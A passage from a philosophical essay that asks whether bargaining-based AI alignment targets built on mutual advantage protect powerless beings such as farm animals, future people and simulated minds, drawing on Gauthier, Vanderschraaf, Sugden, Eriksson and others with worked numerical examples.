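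Moret replies by imagining two narrower versions of the proposal. One extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds the system, and the other only those of men. The chief executive might, on reflection, want to give everybody's interests equal weight, but there is a real chance that he wouldn't, so we wouldn't accept this version if we could include everyone. Moret thinks animals are in the same position with respect to humans, because their interests would affect the system only as far as humans turned out to care about them.

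Moret argues that the risk is even greater for animals than for the people left out of the narrower lists. Humans tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and already cause immense suffering to farm animals for the sake of taste. An advanced civilization that neglected non-humans could also spread wild animals to other planets or run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. Moret therefore proposes a sentientist version of coherent extrapolated volition that directly includes the interests of all sentient beings, including possible digital minds. He allows that other considerations could outweigh his reasons for trying to build it.

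Yudkowsky's argument is weaker than it may seem as a defence of neutrality. If reflection can be trusted to bring in everybody who matters, it's unclear why the list should include all existing humans rather than a smaller group of thoughtful ones. There may be good reasons to include them all, such as fairness to the people who would be left out, but these are moral reasons. Moret's sentientist list also rests on a moral judgement, as Seth Baum's argument about standing would lead us to expect.

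The human-only list also includes people without bargaining power. A newborn baby in a remote village can't add to the surplus or threaten anyone, but the standard proposal includes the baby. A designer who starts with all existing humans has therefore already made a moral judgement about who counts, and adding a trustee for hens extends a protection that some powerless humans already had.

### Leaving everything to power

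A defender of mutual advantage can avoid most of these judgements by letting actual power determine the terms. The baseline is then whatever would happen without an agreement, and the parties are those whose cooperation the others need. Each party decides for itself what it wants, and the shares are whatever the parties negotiate. The designer doesn't need to assume symmetry, because a real negotiation can produce a particular outcome even if rationality allows many.

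Binmore takes a similar approach. He opens a paper on the social contract with Machiavelli's advice to study power as it is, not as we would like it to be, and he assumes that only rational self-interest constrains agents. He still hopes to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion, which would give us a fair contract without moral premises. But according to the encyclopedia, his argument also relies on biological evolution to supply the background conditions. Even if evolution has made people's dealings with each other roughly egalitarian, there's no reason to expect the same result in a bargain between a company with a powerful AI system and everyone else.

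Without such a background, few people would call the resulting target fair. The bargain would also reward parties for becoming able to threaten others. Suppose the first party spends 5 units on weapons that raise its fallback from 30 to 50. The Nash rule now gives it 70 units instead of 60, a net gain of 5 units after the weapons. The second party loses 10 units, so the two parties together have 5 fewer. A designer could ignore fallbacks that a party improved by preparing to hurt somebody, but would then need to distinguish legitimate advantages from illegitimate ones.

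Leaving the outcome to power still requires some judgement. Whoever builds the system has to decide that it should follow the agreement, and might have to explain this to people who had no say in it. But a builder who decides this to avoid a war, or because the parties are paying, needn't claim that the outcome is just. In such a case the reply to the collapse objection fails, because the unprotected bargain could do without a moral theory and a reserved share for animals would introduce one.

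### When the bargain is hypothetical

An AI developer who models a negotiation can't leave everything to power in this way. If the model represents real states, the developer can try to estimate what each would get without a deal. If it represents moral views, the developer has to invent a disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose one that makes the resulting theory satisfactory. That is a sensible way to build a theory of moral uncertainty, but the theorist then judges the baseline partly by the answers it gives. The bargain therefore can't settle a dispute with someone who finds those answers unsatisfactory.

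One of their suggestions is to use "doing nothing" as the baseline. This sounds neutral, but it can decide the outcome. Suppose two moral views have equal support and there are two options, each worth 1 on one view and 0 on the other. Lotteries between the options are allowed. If both views have a baseline of 0, the Nash rule selects a coin flip. Now suppose that doing nothing is worth 0.5 on the first view and −0.5 on the second. If the first view's favourite has probability $p$, the product of the gains is

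$$(p - 0.5)(1.5 - p).$$

This is largest when $p$ is 1, so the first view gets its favourite for certain. Neither view's support nor its opinion of the two options has changed. The second view loses everything it had in the coin flip because its adherents think inaction is especially bad.

The developer therefore can't defend the output just by saying that the simulated parties agreed to it. A different baseline, scale or list would have led them to agree to something else. Running the model with several plausible inputs might help show which results stay the same, but the developer would still have to decide which inputs were plausible.

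### How much an assumption costs the parties

In modelled bargains, then, protected and unprotected targets can differ only in degree. In some cases a party may even lose more under the unprotected bargain. When the first party's real fallback is 30, reserving 10 units for animals reduces its share by 5 units. Using equal division as the baseline reduces its share by 10, although no animal gets anything. If the first party is a state that cares only about its own share, it should therefore prefer reserving units for animals to using the equal baseline.

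But the state may object to more than what it gives up. Its citizens might think that states owe each other equal treatment but owe animals nothing. They could then accept the equal baseline on moral grounds and still see the reserved share as somebody else's ethics. Accepting one moral assumption gives them no reason to accept another. If the designers wanted to rely on as few disputed claims as possible, finding one in the original bargain could equally be a reason to remove it.

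Assumptions that are each acceptable alone can also combine to produce a bargain that one party rejects. Suppose the first party could get 48 units without a deal, while the second party's fallback is 10. If the designers reserve 10 units for animals and otherwise use the real fallbacks, the first party gets 64 and accepts. If they use the equal baseline but reserve nothing for animals, it gets 50 and still accepts. If they do both, the two parties split the remaining 90 units equally. The first party then gets only 45, so it rejects the deal and the animals lose their 10 units.

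## Whether the powerful have reasons of their own to protect the powerless

In all the examples so far, A and B gained nothing from the units that went to C. If protecting C also served their own ends, the collapse objection would fail at step 2, which says that mutual advantage gives the powerless nothing beyond what others happen to want for them. It would also fail at step 4, which says that protections rest on a moral premise. In *Strategic Justice* (2019), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf uses game theory to argue in detail that self-interested people could follow a rule of sharing with others who will never give anything back.

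### Vanderschraaf's game

His model is the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game, which *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) describes and criticizes. People meet in pairs, with a new partner each round. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good for both of them by rejecting it. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider can safely keep everything. Chance assigns the roles. Most people are sometimes providers and sometimes inactive, as when they fall ill, but some may be inactive all their lives.

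Vanderschraaf's rule for this game depends on a person's record. Providers offer half of the good to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. A person becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one, however generous. A provider who gives nothing to an innocent inactive recipient therefore faces no penalty in that round, but in later rounds other providers offer them nothing and active recipients destroy the goods. Someone who is always inactive never makes an offer, so they never become guilty and providers have to keep offering them half.

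People who expect to be provider and recipient about equally often might want the rule to cover inactive recipients, because sharing can help the recipient more than it hurts the provider. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the share they get, so the whole good is worth 1 and half of it is worth about 0.71. Splitting the good equally then lowers the provider's utility by about 0.29 and raises the recipient's by about 0.71.

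Vanderschraaf also considers a person who, as a provider, only ever meets inactive recipients. According to Eriksson, this person still does better under the rule than under one that covers only active recipients, provided they are inactive themselves for more than 0.2929 of the time. The square-root example gives the same figure. If someone is inactive in a fraction $\lambda$ of rounds and a provider in the rest, the two rules are equally good for them when

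$$0.7071\,\lambda = 0.2929\,(1 - \lambda),$$

and the solution is $\lambda = 0.2929$. For someone who is never inactive, sharing with inactive recipients is only a cost.

### How long the game has to last

The threat of punishment works only if people expect to meet again. Sugden (2021), in a reply to Vanderschraaf, states this condition for a simpler game of his own. He bases the game on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection when one of them fell ill. In each period of the game, one randomly selected worker is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. A contribution costs the giver much less than it benefits the sick worker. Anyone who refuses a required contribution loses their good standing, and the others needn't help them until they make a required contribution. This rule sustains itself if the probability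 that the game ends after each period is "not too high".

Sugden then adds vulnerable members, who fall sick as often as the others and can never contribute, but always keep their good standing. The rule still sustains itself if the vulnerable members aren't too large a proportion of the group.

Suppose there are ten members, one of them vulnerable, and each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the sick person. Over ten typical periods, a contributor is sick once and receives 24 from the other eight contributors. The contributor gives up 1 in each of the other nine periods, for a net gain of 15. Refusing once saves 1, but the refuser then has a one-in-ten chance of being sick in the next period and losing the 24. Allowing for the chance of being sick several times in a row, a contributor gains nothing by refusing as long as the game has at least a 40% chance of continuing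 after each period.

The table compares three rules by what each contributor gains over ten periods.

| Rule | One vulnerable member | Six vulnerable members |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 0 |
| Contributors help everyone | 15 | 0 |
| Contributors help only each other | 16 | 6 |

With one vulnerable member, all three rules can be equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by breaking the rule while everyone else follows it. Under the third rule, a worker who helped the vulnerable member would lose 1 and get nothing for it, because refusing wouldn't affect the worker's standing. Contributors do slightly better under this rule than under the inclusive one.

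Eriksson makes the same point about Vanderschraaf's game, where providers who exclude only the permanently inactive divide the same amount among fewer people. She grants that providers would have to include everyone if they couldn't tell who was permanently inactive, but thinks that in reality it's usually easy to tell. This kind of uncertainty would protect hens even less, because they are easier to distinguish from people who may one day be useful.

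She also notes that with the right punishments, self-interested people can sustain almost any behaviour. For example, the ten workers could have a rule that members who are able to contribute must each pay 1 every ten periods towards a statue of the group's founder. This would cost a contributor as much as helping the vulnerable member does, and the threat of losing good standing could enforce it just as well. So the punishments explain why people keep to an inclusive rule once they have it, but not why they would adopt it, which is what needs explaining for a bargained target.

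### Justice or humanity

Sugden doesn't think the relationship between the vulnerable and everyone else in this game is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would make that agreement with someone who could never help. He thinks people may extend the practice to the vulnerable once it has started, because it is a small mental step from "everyone who isn't sick should contribute" to "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can". They may also find it inhumane to deny such important insurance to someone who, through no fault of their own, can't contribute. Once they've changed the rule, each of them has a self-interested reason to follow it.

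Sugden takes this two-stage picture from David Hume, who held that rules of justice begin in self-interest and that people later come to see them as moral obligations through sympathy. Hume thought that obligations of humanity, such as a father's duty to care for his children, don't begin in self-interest. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist or to make us feel their resentment. He thought we would have an obligation of humanity to treat them gently, but no obligation of justice toward them. Sugden sees no need to insist that aid to the vulnerable is a matter of justice, because an obligation of humanity can be just as strict.

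That answer may be satisfactory in a theory of moral psychology, but it doesn't help designers who need to refute step 4, because an obligation of humanity is a moral reason. If A and B feel the obligation, they will ask for C's protection themselves, which step 2 already allows for. If they don't, the designers have to impose it.

Vanderschraaf would prefer to count the protection as part of justice for mutual advantage. The usual assumption, which he calls the Contribution Requirement, is that only those who contribute may share in the surplus. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that the theory can do without it. He adds that a society without this requirement might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures, so the real danger is that the theory includes too much. In the later book, he expects communities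 to limit membership to humans anyway, because that boundary is obvious. If he's right, his theory permits protection for hens but gives little reason to expect it.

Eriksson objects that dropping the requirement brings in the moral assumption that people should share with anyone who doesn't refuse to do their part. Vanderschraaf criticizes Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of a supposedly self-interested bargain, and Eriksson thinks Vanderschraaf has done something similar. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, also worries that Vanderschraaf goes outside the bounds of mutual advantage after accusing others of doing so. Vanderschraaf says only that self-interested people can choose to include the vulnerable, and the inclusive row of the table supports that. The criticism seems right against the stronger claim that they would choose to.

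### Possible, guaranteed or likely

Showing that a society based on mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable answers only one of the three objections that Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*. The first objection is that such a society can't protect them, which a single example like Vanderschraaf's game refutes. The second is that it might protect them but needn't. Van Schoelandt accepts that mutual advantage offers no guarantee, so its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. The third objection is that protection is improbable, and he recommends research on the conditions that make it more or less likely.

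Jeppe von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, thinks Vanderschraaf's game doesn't answer the objection. As he understands it, justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, whether or not they are vulnerable. A game in which concern for the vulnerable appears only in some situations can't meet that demand. Designers who never claimed that their target was just could decline to meet it. Many protected bargains would fail it too, since it's hard to see equal concern in a division that gives A 55 units and the animals 10. But von Platz's argument does suggest that proving protection is possible would do little to reassure anyone acting for C, who would want to know what A and B will choose.

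Van Schoelandt also distinguishes receiving the benefits of justice from being owed them. Suppose two companies agree to give hens more space because each wants to stop the other from undercutting it. The hens benefit, but each company owes the extra space to its competitor. If both later decide that smaller cages would be more profitable, they can release each other from the agreement without wronging anyone they owed the space to.

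### Insurance against losing power

A party that is powerful now may lose its power, which gives it a reason to want protection for the powerless. Eriksson allows that people who become severely disabled through accident or illness might receive support for this reason, if self-interested people would agree to social insurance.

Suppose that A expects 60 units but has a 10% chance of losing its position and getting nothing, and that A's utility is again the square root of what it gets. Without insurance, its expected utility is

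$$0.9\sqrt{60} \approx 6.97.$$

If A gives up 4 units whenever it keeps its position, in return for 20 units if it loses it, its expected utility is

$$0.9\sqrt{56} + 0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 7.18.$$

A should accept, although on average it contributes 3.6 units and gets back only 2. No moral premise is involved, and A's reason gets stronger as its future becomes less certain.

However, insurance covers only positions that A could end up in. A state could lose a war or fall behind in technology, so it has a reason to protect defeated states. Its leaders could lose office, grow old or become ill, so they have reasons to protect political opponents and the sick. Someone who expects to live on as a simulated mind would have a reason to protect digital minds. But nobody in the negotiation will become a hen, be born with a severe disability or be born a thousand years from now. If A gave up 4 units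 for insurance against being a hen, it would get nothing in return.

The terms of the insurance could protect some of these beings by accident. A scheme that pays anyone who can't work covers people disabled from birth, and the parties may not bother to exclude them if they are few. In the ten-worker example, each contributor would gain only 1 unit in 16 by excluding the one vulnerable member, so a little sympathy could outweigh that gain.

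The same example suggests that animals would fare much worse. Contributors gain nothing from a rule that helps everyone when there are six vulnerable members, and farm animals outnumber people. An animal may need less than a person does, but the parties would still gain far more by leaving animals out.

### Paying for peace

Michael Moehler offers another self-interested reason in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* (2010). The ordinary Nash rule can leave a party with too little to live on, and someone in that position has little reason to keep the agreement. His stabilised Nash solution first secures everyone's basic needs, if there is enough, and then divides the rest according to bargaining power. Moehler later made the principle part of a two-level theory, where it applies to people who don't share a morality.

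In the division of 100 units, the ordinary Nash rule gives A 60 and B 40. Suppose B requires 45 units to meet its basic needs and will resort to sabotage if it gets less, which would reduce A's share by 10. A would end up with 50 under the ordinary division, so it does better by giving B 5 more units and keeping 55. Both parties are better off with this floor for B than in a conflict, so A has a reason to accept it even if it doesn't care about B.

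The argument depends on what B would do if it didn't get what it needs. If C needs 20 units and gets nothing, A faces no threat of sabotage, so it saves nothing by providing them. The conclusion changes if C stands for people whose families would riot, but their protection then depends on how much trouble the families can cause. Van Schoelandt points out that Moehler's account is also explicitly sensitive to differences in bargaining position between people with different productive capacities. So the stabilised solution gives a good reason for a floor for weak parties, but not for powerless ones.

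Harm to the powerless can endanger the powerful in other ways. Crowded farms can spread disease to people, for example, which gives A and B a reason to change how hens live. But they could instead deal with that danger by killing infected flocks.

### Trust and other contributions

Perhaps people who seem unable to contribute actually do. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, argue that philosophers are wrong to treat the social contract as a bargain. They trace this view to a nineteenth-century legal theory on which each party to a contract must receive something in exchange. They see social contracting as a way of building trust, and people who can't bargain can still trust others and be trusted. Their contribution doesn't have to go to the particular person who helped them, because it can benefit the whole cooperative scheme. People who trust their institutions are more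 willing to take risks to support them.

Eriksson doubts that this gives self-interested people enough reason to share. People don't have to be disabled to trust each other, so the extra trust might not make up for what others give up by including those who can offer nothing else. She adds that some disabled people show great goodwill and others don't, just like everyone else. Her reply is convincing if each person's share has to be justified by the trust that person adds. But Silvers and Francis have a broader idea of agreement, in which people may also act together for reasons that aren't self-interested. This makes their theory more attractive but less useful as an answer to step 4.

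A more self-interested version of the argument depends on how third parties react. A small country might be readier to believe A's promises if it saw A protecting beings that couldn't retaliate, since the country could one day be unable to retaliate too. A gives up 5 units by reserving 10 for animals, so it would benefit only if the extra trust were worth more than 5 units and A couldn't earn that trust by giving up less, for instance by admitting inspectors. Third parties would also have to see A's treatment of hens as evidence of how A would treat them. This seems doubtful, since many people are kind to their neighbours and eat factory-farmed chicken.

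Eriksson considers several other ways vulnerable people might contribute. Whether an impairment prevents someone from working depends partly on how a society is organised, and a person who can't climb stairs may need only a ramp to work. But under mutual advantage, the others would pay for the ramp only if they expected to get back more than it cost. Refraining from crime could also count as a contribution, but someone who can do little damage can't expect much in return.

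Vulnerable people can also give love to those who support them. Eriksson thinks this is a bad basis for a right to resources, because a person's survival would depend on making a supporter feel loved, and the supporter could be abusive without losing anything. Relying on love would also favour dogs over hens. A hen contributes eggs but can't withhold them, so the farmer has reason to treat her only as well as laying requires. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) argues that none of the answers to the vulnerability objection solves the problem.

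### Experiments with a player who has no say

Laboratory games give some idea of how people treat a powerless third person. In *Information, Strategic Behavior, and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Werner Güth and Eric van Damme (1998) had one player propose how to divide 120 points among three people. A second player could accept the proposal or reject it, and a rejection left all three with nothing. The third player had no say. Proposers offered the second player a substantial share but left very little for the third, and second players were hardly willing to reject a proposal for the third player's sake.

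This is close to the situation of A, B and C. The proposer needed the second player's agreement and offered them a share to get it. The second player could have used the veto on behalf of the third, but only by giving up their own share. So if designers give B a veto to protect C, B may not use it for that purpose.

Chuan and Zhang (2025) studied a different game, in which nobody could reject anything. In the simplest version, one player could keep 3 units, leaving a powerless player with 0, or give up 1 unit so that the powerless player got 2. Players gave up the unit in 44.7% of cases. Two other versions added another player, who first decided whether to give to the player making this choice.

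| Version | First player gives | Middle player gives after receiving | Middle player gives after receiving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision by the first player | – | 44.7% | – |
| Middle player can give only after receiving | 40.2% | 53.1% | Not possible |
| Middle player can always give | 39.0% | 54.1% | 23.3% |

In the first row, the middle player starts with the same 3 units as someone who has received a gift. These rates imply that the last player gets something about 45% of the time in the first version, 21% in the second and 35% in the third. The last player does worse when help depends on more people.

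Many players gave without any threat of punishment, so material self-interest can't be the whole explanation. This is evidence that people bring some concern for the powerless to a negotiation, but it doesn't show that protecting the powerless benefits the powerful. The sums were also small and the recipients human, so a company that expects to lose billions by changing how it farms might be less generous.

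### When the target is fixed once

Vanderschraaf's and Sugden's games depend on what happens after people agree, but if an AI system's target were fixed permanently, there might be no later rounds in which to punish anyone. In the ten-worker example, a contributor who knew the current period was the last would save 1 by refusing to pay and lose nothing.

An AI system that enforced the target could solve this problem by collecting the contributions itself. But it would just as reliably enforce the rule that excludes the vulnerable, under which each contributor gets 16 instead of 15.

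Enforcement by an AI system could also remove an accidental source of protection for the vulnerable. Eriksson finds it plausible that humans evolved to share with the vulnerable because keeping track of who would recover wasn't worth the effort. An advanced AI system could keep track of this with very little effort. If the parties instructed it to help only people likely to return the help, it could follow that instruction more precisely than any village could.

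Moehler's reason for meeting basic needs would also weaken. If the system could prevent B's sabotage, A would no longer have to give B anything to keep the peace. B could still insist on 45 units before signing, as long as A needed its signature. Trust between the parties would matter less once the system enforced their promises, although they would have to trust the system.

Insurance carries over better, because a party that can't renegotiate after losing its power has only one chance to protect itself. It needs someone to enforce that protection when it can no longer insist on it, and a reliable AI system could do that. But a party needs this insurance only if its share depends on something that may change later, such as its output or its number of votes. If the target guarantees A 60 units whatever happens, A needs no further insurance.

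A target needn't be completely fixed. The parties might review it every ten years, or they might keep trading with each other and use that trade to punish anyone who broke the agreement. Repeated dealings would support protection for C if the parties had agreed to punish those who neglected C. But they would still need a reason to include C in that agreement, and the same punishments could enforce a target that gave C nothing.

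The powerful therefore have the strongest reasons to protect people whose position they might one day be in, up to the level of support they would want for themselves. They also have a reason to meet the basic needs of the weak as long as the weak can cause trouble. An insurance scheme may also protect people disabled from birth, because they are few and its terms can't easily separate them from others, but that protection is less secure. Self-interest gives the powerful very little reason to protect farm animals or people in the distant future. When A and B divide the 100 units, they have no self-interested reason to reserve 10 for the animals unless doing so brings them something else, such as another country's trust. Without such a benefit, either the parties must already care about animals or the designers must rely on a moral premise (step 4).

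## Protections as a stage before bargaining

One reply to the collapse objection is that if self-interest won't protect hens or future people, designers could settle their protection before the parties negotiate. This first stage limits what the parties may bargain over, and mutual advantage governs everything they agree on afterwards. Similarly, a house seller can't include the neighbour's garden in the deal, but within that limit buyer and seller each look after their own interests.

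Gauthier's theory puts protections before bargaining, but he meant them for people who cooperate with one another, not for those who have nothing to offer.

### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, argues that the starting point of a bargain must exclude all taking of advantage, meaning bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. He calls this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land for themselves leave "enough, and as good" for everyone else. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, explains that the proviso forbids worsening another person's situation, except to avoid worsening one's own. A has worsened B's situation if B would have fared better in A's absence.

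In the division of 100 units, suppose that A and B would each have produced 20 units if they had never met, and that their fallbacks are 30 and 10 only because A took 10 units from B. A bargain from those fallbacks gives them 60 and 40. The proviso restores the starting point to 20 each, so they get 50 each. (Gauthier's bargaining rule isn't Nash's, but when the parties are dividing units of a single good it also splits the surplus equally.)

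The proviso allows unequal outcomes. If A could produce 40 units alone without taking anything from B, A's starting point would be 40 and B's would be 20. A would then get 60 and B would get 40, and Gauthier would have no objection.

He explains the idea with a parable about masters and slaves. Forcing the slaves to work is a heavy burden on the masters, so they consider freeing the slaves in exchange for continued voluntary service. Everyone would be better off than under slavery. But once freed, the slaves have no reason to keep serving, because the terms were attractive only compared with coercion. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes Gauthier on someone who seizes the products of his labour and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

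### Why rational bargainers might accept it

The economist James Buchanan held that bargaining starts from whatever people would end up with if they were free to raid each other. In his model, a good falls from the sky on two people, and each can put effort into taking the other's portion or defending their own. Torek (1994) describes this model and Gauthier's answer to it in *Liberties, Not Rights*.

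Suppose 50 units fall on each of A and B. If they are equally strong, fighting might leave them with 40 each, so both gain by agreeing to stop. If A is much stronger, fighting might leave A with 60 and B with 20. A bargain that starts from there gives A 70 and B 30, so B must hand over 20 units to someone who no longer raids. Gauthier thinks it would be irrational for B to keep handing them over. Doing so would encourage other people to raid before they bargain, and A's threat to fight again would be empty because resuming the fight would benefit nobody.

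But A's threat is empty only if fighting would leave A worse off than letting B stop paying. Fighting gives A 60 units, less than the 70 it gets while B pays but more than the 50 it would have if B stopped. A therefore has a reason to carry out the threat, unless it has given up its means of raiding or B has built better defences. Gauthier's argument works when the two are equally strong, because fighting would then leave A with 40.

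Gauthier accepts such a limit. According to *24. Morals by Agreement*, he recognises that a party with a large technological advantage may do better by coercing others than by cooperating, and concludes that the proviso applies only between equals. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the proviso for an AI target, since a lead in AI is a technological advantage.

He also argues that people do better if they refuse unfair terms. A broadly compliant person keeps any agreement that benefits them, while a narrowly compliant person keeps only fair ones. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and B's fallback is 10. If A knows that B will accept anything above 10, A can offer 11 and keep 89. If A knows that B will refuse anything below 50, A does best to offer 50. Koons (1994) explains that a society of narrowly compliant people is in equilibrium, because nobody gains by becoming less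 strict about fairness.

Koons also reports Kraus and Coleman's objection that whether it is rational to become narrowly compliant depends on one's expectations. If B expects A to insist on 60 whatever happens, refusing to accept less than 50 leaves B with 10 units instead of 40. A society in which the strong insist on 60 and the weak give in could be just as stable. Gauthier himself allows that people will go along with an unfair deal if it is better than none. The blog post gives the example of South Africa, which could end apartheid without first undoing every act of colonialism.

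### A moral premise brought in early

The philosopher Margaret Moore quotes Gauthier's claim that morality can be generated "from the non-moral premises of rational choice". If the proviso is itself a moral premise, his theory doesn't generate morality that way.

Lehning says that assumptions about rights are moral assumptions. In Gauthier's theory, people bring to the bargain a right to their own abilities and to the fruits of their labour. These rights are the starting point of agreement, so nobody has bargained over them.

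In Gauthier's other derivation, an ideal chooser selects principles without knowing which person in society she is, and she too chooses the proviso. She would gladly gain at others' expense, and she chooses the proviso only because the conditions of the choice prevent her from doing so. Those conditions may already contain the rule she is supposed to discover, and Lehning thinks both of Gauthier's derivations beg the question.

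Other theorists of mutual advantage reject the proviso. Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that complying with a distribution that leaves one worse off is irrational, but disagrees about what "worse off" means. He compares a party's position with what would happen if the negotiators failed to agree, whereas Gauthier compares it with what would have happened if they had never met. On Viminitz's view, the fallbacks in our example are 30 and 10, and A keeps the benefit of what it took. If people who start from self-interest can reach either baseline, the choice between them probably doesn't follow from self-interest.

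The proviso also leaves room for dispute about what belongs to whom. Torek points out that in Buchanan's model, the units that land on B's head would have landed on the ground if B hadn't been there, and A could have picked them up. Taking them leaves A no better off than it would have been without B, so the proviso doesn't forbid it. Torek makes a similar point about someone who grows corn on fertile land that a neighbour would otherwise have farmed. The neighbour may take some of the corn without paying for it, but only enough to make up for having had to use poorer land. But Gauthier thought that the grower's labour gave him a right to full compensation for the crop. Designers who adopted the proviso would have to settle the same kind of dispute over minerals or energy that one party's machines happened to reach first.

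### What the proviso does for the powerless

Suppose C needs 20 units to live and would have nothing if left alone. If A and B give C nothing, C is as well off as it would be without them. The proviso forbids making someone worse off but doesn't require making them better off, so A and B haven't violated it. Likewise, strangers don't violate it by failing to feed a newborn baby whom nobody else feeds.

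The proviso permits some kinds of harm. In Gauthier's example, someone dumps waste in a river upstream from another person. If this is their only contact, the polluter is no better off than if nobody lived downstream, so the polluter hasn't gained by worsening the other's situation. Most harm to future people is like this. A company that leaves toxic waste behind would save the same money if nobody were born to suffer from it. Likewise, someone who clears a forest to grow crops usually gains from the land, not from displacing the animals that lived there.

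Farmed hens are different, because the farmer does profit from them. But most of them would never have existed without farmers, so it's unclear what we should compare their lives with. This is a problem for the proviso, as it is for a trustee who represents people whom a policy causes to exist.

A more basic limit is that, as Torek explains, Gauthier thinks it is rational to accept the proviso only insofar as people expect to benefit from cooperating with one another. Hens and future people can't offer A and B any benefit in return for restraint. So Gauthier's argument gives A no reason to stop, even when A gains by taking something that C would otherwise have had. Designers could still extend the proviso to C, which would protect some wild animals from exploitation. But they would need another justification, and the proviso still wouldn't provide the aid that C needs.

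### Barry's two stages

Barry classes theories like Gauthier's as two-stage theories. The first stage establishes what each party would have without an agreement, and the second selects an outcome that is better for everyone. He contrasts them with original-position theories like Rawls's, which are based on what people would choose in a suitably designed situation.

Dividing the problem this way clarifies what a moral first stage can achieve. Barry worries that a party will upset terms that understate its power. The proviso doesn't cause this problem when A's real fallback is 30, because A gets 50.

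If A could get 55 by force, leaving B with 5, A would do better to refuse the proviso's 50. Starting the first stage from 55 and 5 would satisfy A, who would then get 75, but the threat of force would have decided the result.

### A two-stage bargain for AI users

A more technical two-stage design, proposed in an online discussion about AI alignment, uses a bargain at both stages. It is meant to guarantee every user a good life of their own, even if many other users disapprove of that life. Its proposer worries that in an ordinary bargain, a majority could use their influence to stop a minority from living in a way the majority dislikes.

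The first bargain therefore ignores what users want for one another. Let $x_i$ be user $i$'s experiences, $x_{-i}$ everyone else's experiences, and $y$ the things that nobody can observe directly but that people may still care about. The design replaces the user's utility function $u_i$ with

$$\tilde{u}_i(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'}\, u_i(x_i, x', y).$$

User $i$'s adjusted utility rates each outcome as if everyone else were living exactly as user $i$ would like. The users first bargain over these adjusted utilities, and the disagreement point is that everybody dies, on the assumption that this would happen if nobody built an aligned system. The AI then calculates each user's real utility for the resulting outcome. Those values become the disagreement point for a second bargain, over the real utilities.

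Suppose A and B would each get a utility of 10 from an otherwise good life and 0 from death. A's unusual way of living adds 6 to A's utility, but B's dislike of it lowers B's by 5. If they bargained once using their real utilities, the Nash rule would let A live that way with a probability of only one in six. Under the two-stage design, the first bargain leaves out B's dislike and lets A live that way, which gives real utilities of 16 for A and 5 for B. In the second bargain, B would like A to change but has nothing to offer that would make up for A's loss, so the outcome stays the same.

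The second bargain matters more when both sides have something to give up. Suppose each has a habit that raises its own utility by 2 and lowers the other's by 5. After the first bargain, both keep their habits and each has a real utility of 7. In the second bargain, both agree to stop, and each has a real utility of 10.

Another participant in the discussion objected that one user might want an experience that contains an exact simulation of another user suffering. Suppose A wants this, and it again raises A's value by 6 and lowers B's by 5. The first bargain allows the simulation because it is part of A's own experience. The resulting values, 16 for A and 5 for B, become the baseline for the second bargain, so B can't have the simulation removed unless A agrees, no matter how much it horrifies B. The design could instead treat the simulated person as a user whose experiences should go as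 B wants. But then someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering might have to experience Hitler's fantasies coming true.

The proposer hoped to find a better adjustment that would exclude the running of other users' minds from a user's preferences entirely. Almost anything A saw would then count as satisfying A's wish to see B suffer. The critic replied that A might get around this by asking for strong evidence that the person suffering really was B. Neither showed whether a suitable adjustment exists.

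B's loss of 5 also measures only how much B minds the simulation. If the simulated person can suffer, the calculation leaves that suffering out, because only people alive when the system launches count as users. One of the proposer's reasons for this limit is that the launch needs only those people's support. Users could even create simulated people of low status to dominate them. The proposer admitted that this could be bad but still preferred it to human extinction.

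Future people also depend on the users' goodwill. The critic imagined that 90% of users wanted to let future people join later negotiations, while the other 10% would agree only if they kept their own bargaining power. The proposer accepted that the 10% would keep a tenth of the power forever in exchange for their support. So this first stage protects the users from one another but gives animals, future people and simulated people no protection of their own.

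### Where one agent ends and another begins

An AI system has to distinguish A's experiences from B's in order to ignore what A wants for B. The simulated copy is a problem because its experiences seem to belong to both.

Critch argues in his essays on boundaries that standard utility theory lacks a concept needed for questions like this. A boundary in his sense separates a living system from its surroundings, as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border does. We can't work out from two parties' utility functions what it would mean for them to leave each other alone. If a bargain is supposed to improve on being left alone, somebody has to settle the boundaries before the disagreement point is well defined. In our example, the parties start at 20 and 20 if the 10 units that A took were inside B's boundary, and at 30 and 10 if nobody owned them.

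A rule against crossing boundaries could help some powerless beings. A hen has a skin whether or not she has anything to trade, so the rule would forbid much of what happens on a factory farm. But knowing from biology where a hen's body ends doesn't establish that A has to respect it. The rule would also do little for people who don't exist yet, or for a baby who needs someone to cross the boundary and feed it.

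### The regress

All these designs need someone to decide what goes into the first stage. Lehning suggests that Gauthier's theory would be stronger with two agreements, an earlier one on rights and a later one on how to divide the surplus. This might work for the two original parties, but C can't take part in the earlier agreement either. If A and B bargain over whether C has a right to 10 units, the Nash rule again gives C nothing unless one of them cares about C.

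The designers could give C a trustee in the earlier negotiation, but that would require an even earlier decision to appoint one. If A and B made that decision by bargaining, they would have no more reason to appoint a trustee than to grant the right directly. Adding further stages doesn't help, because C is powerless in all of them.

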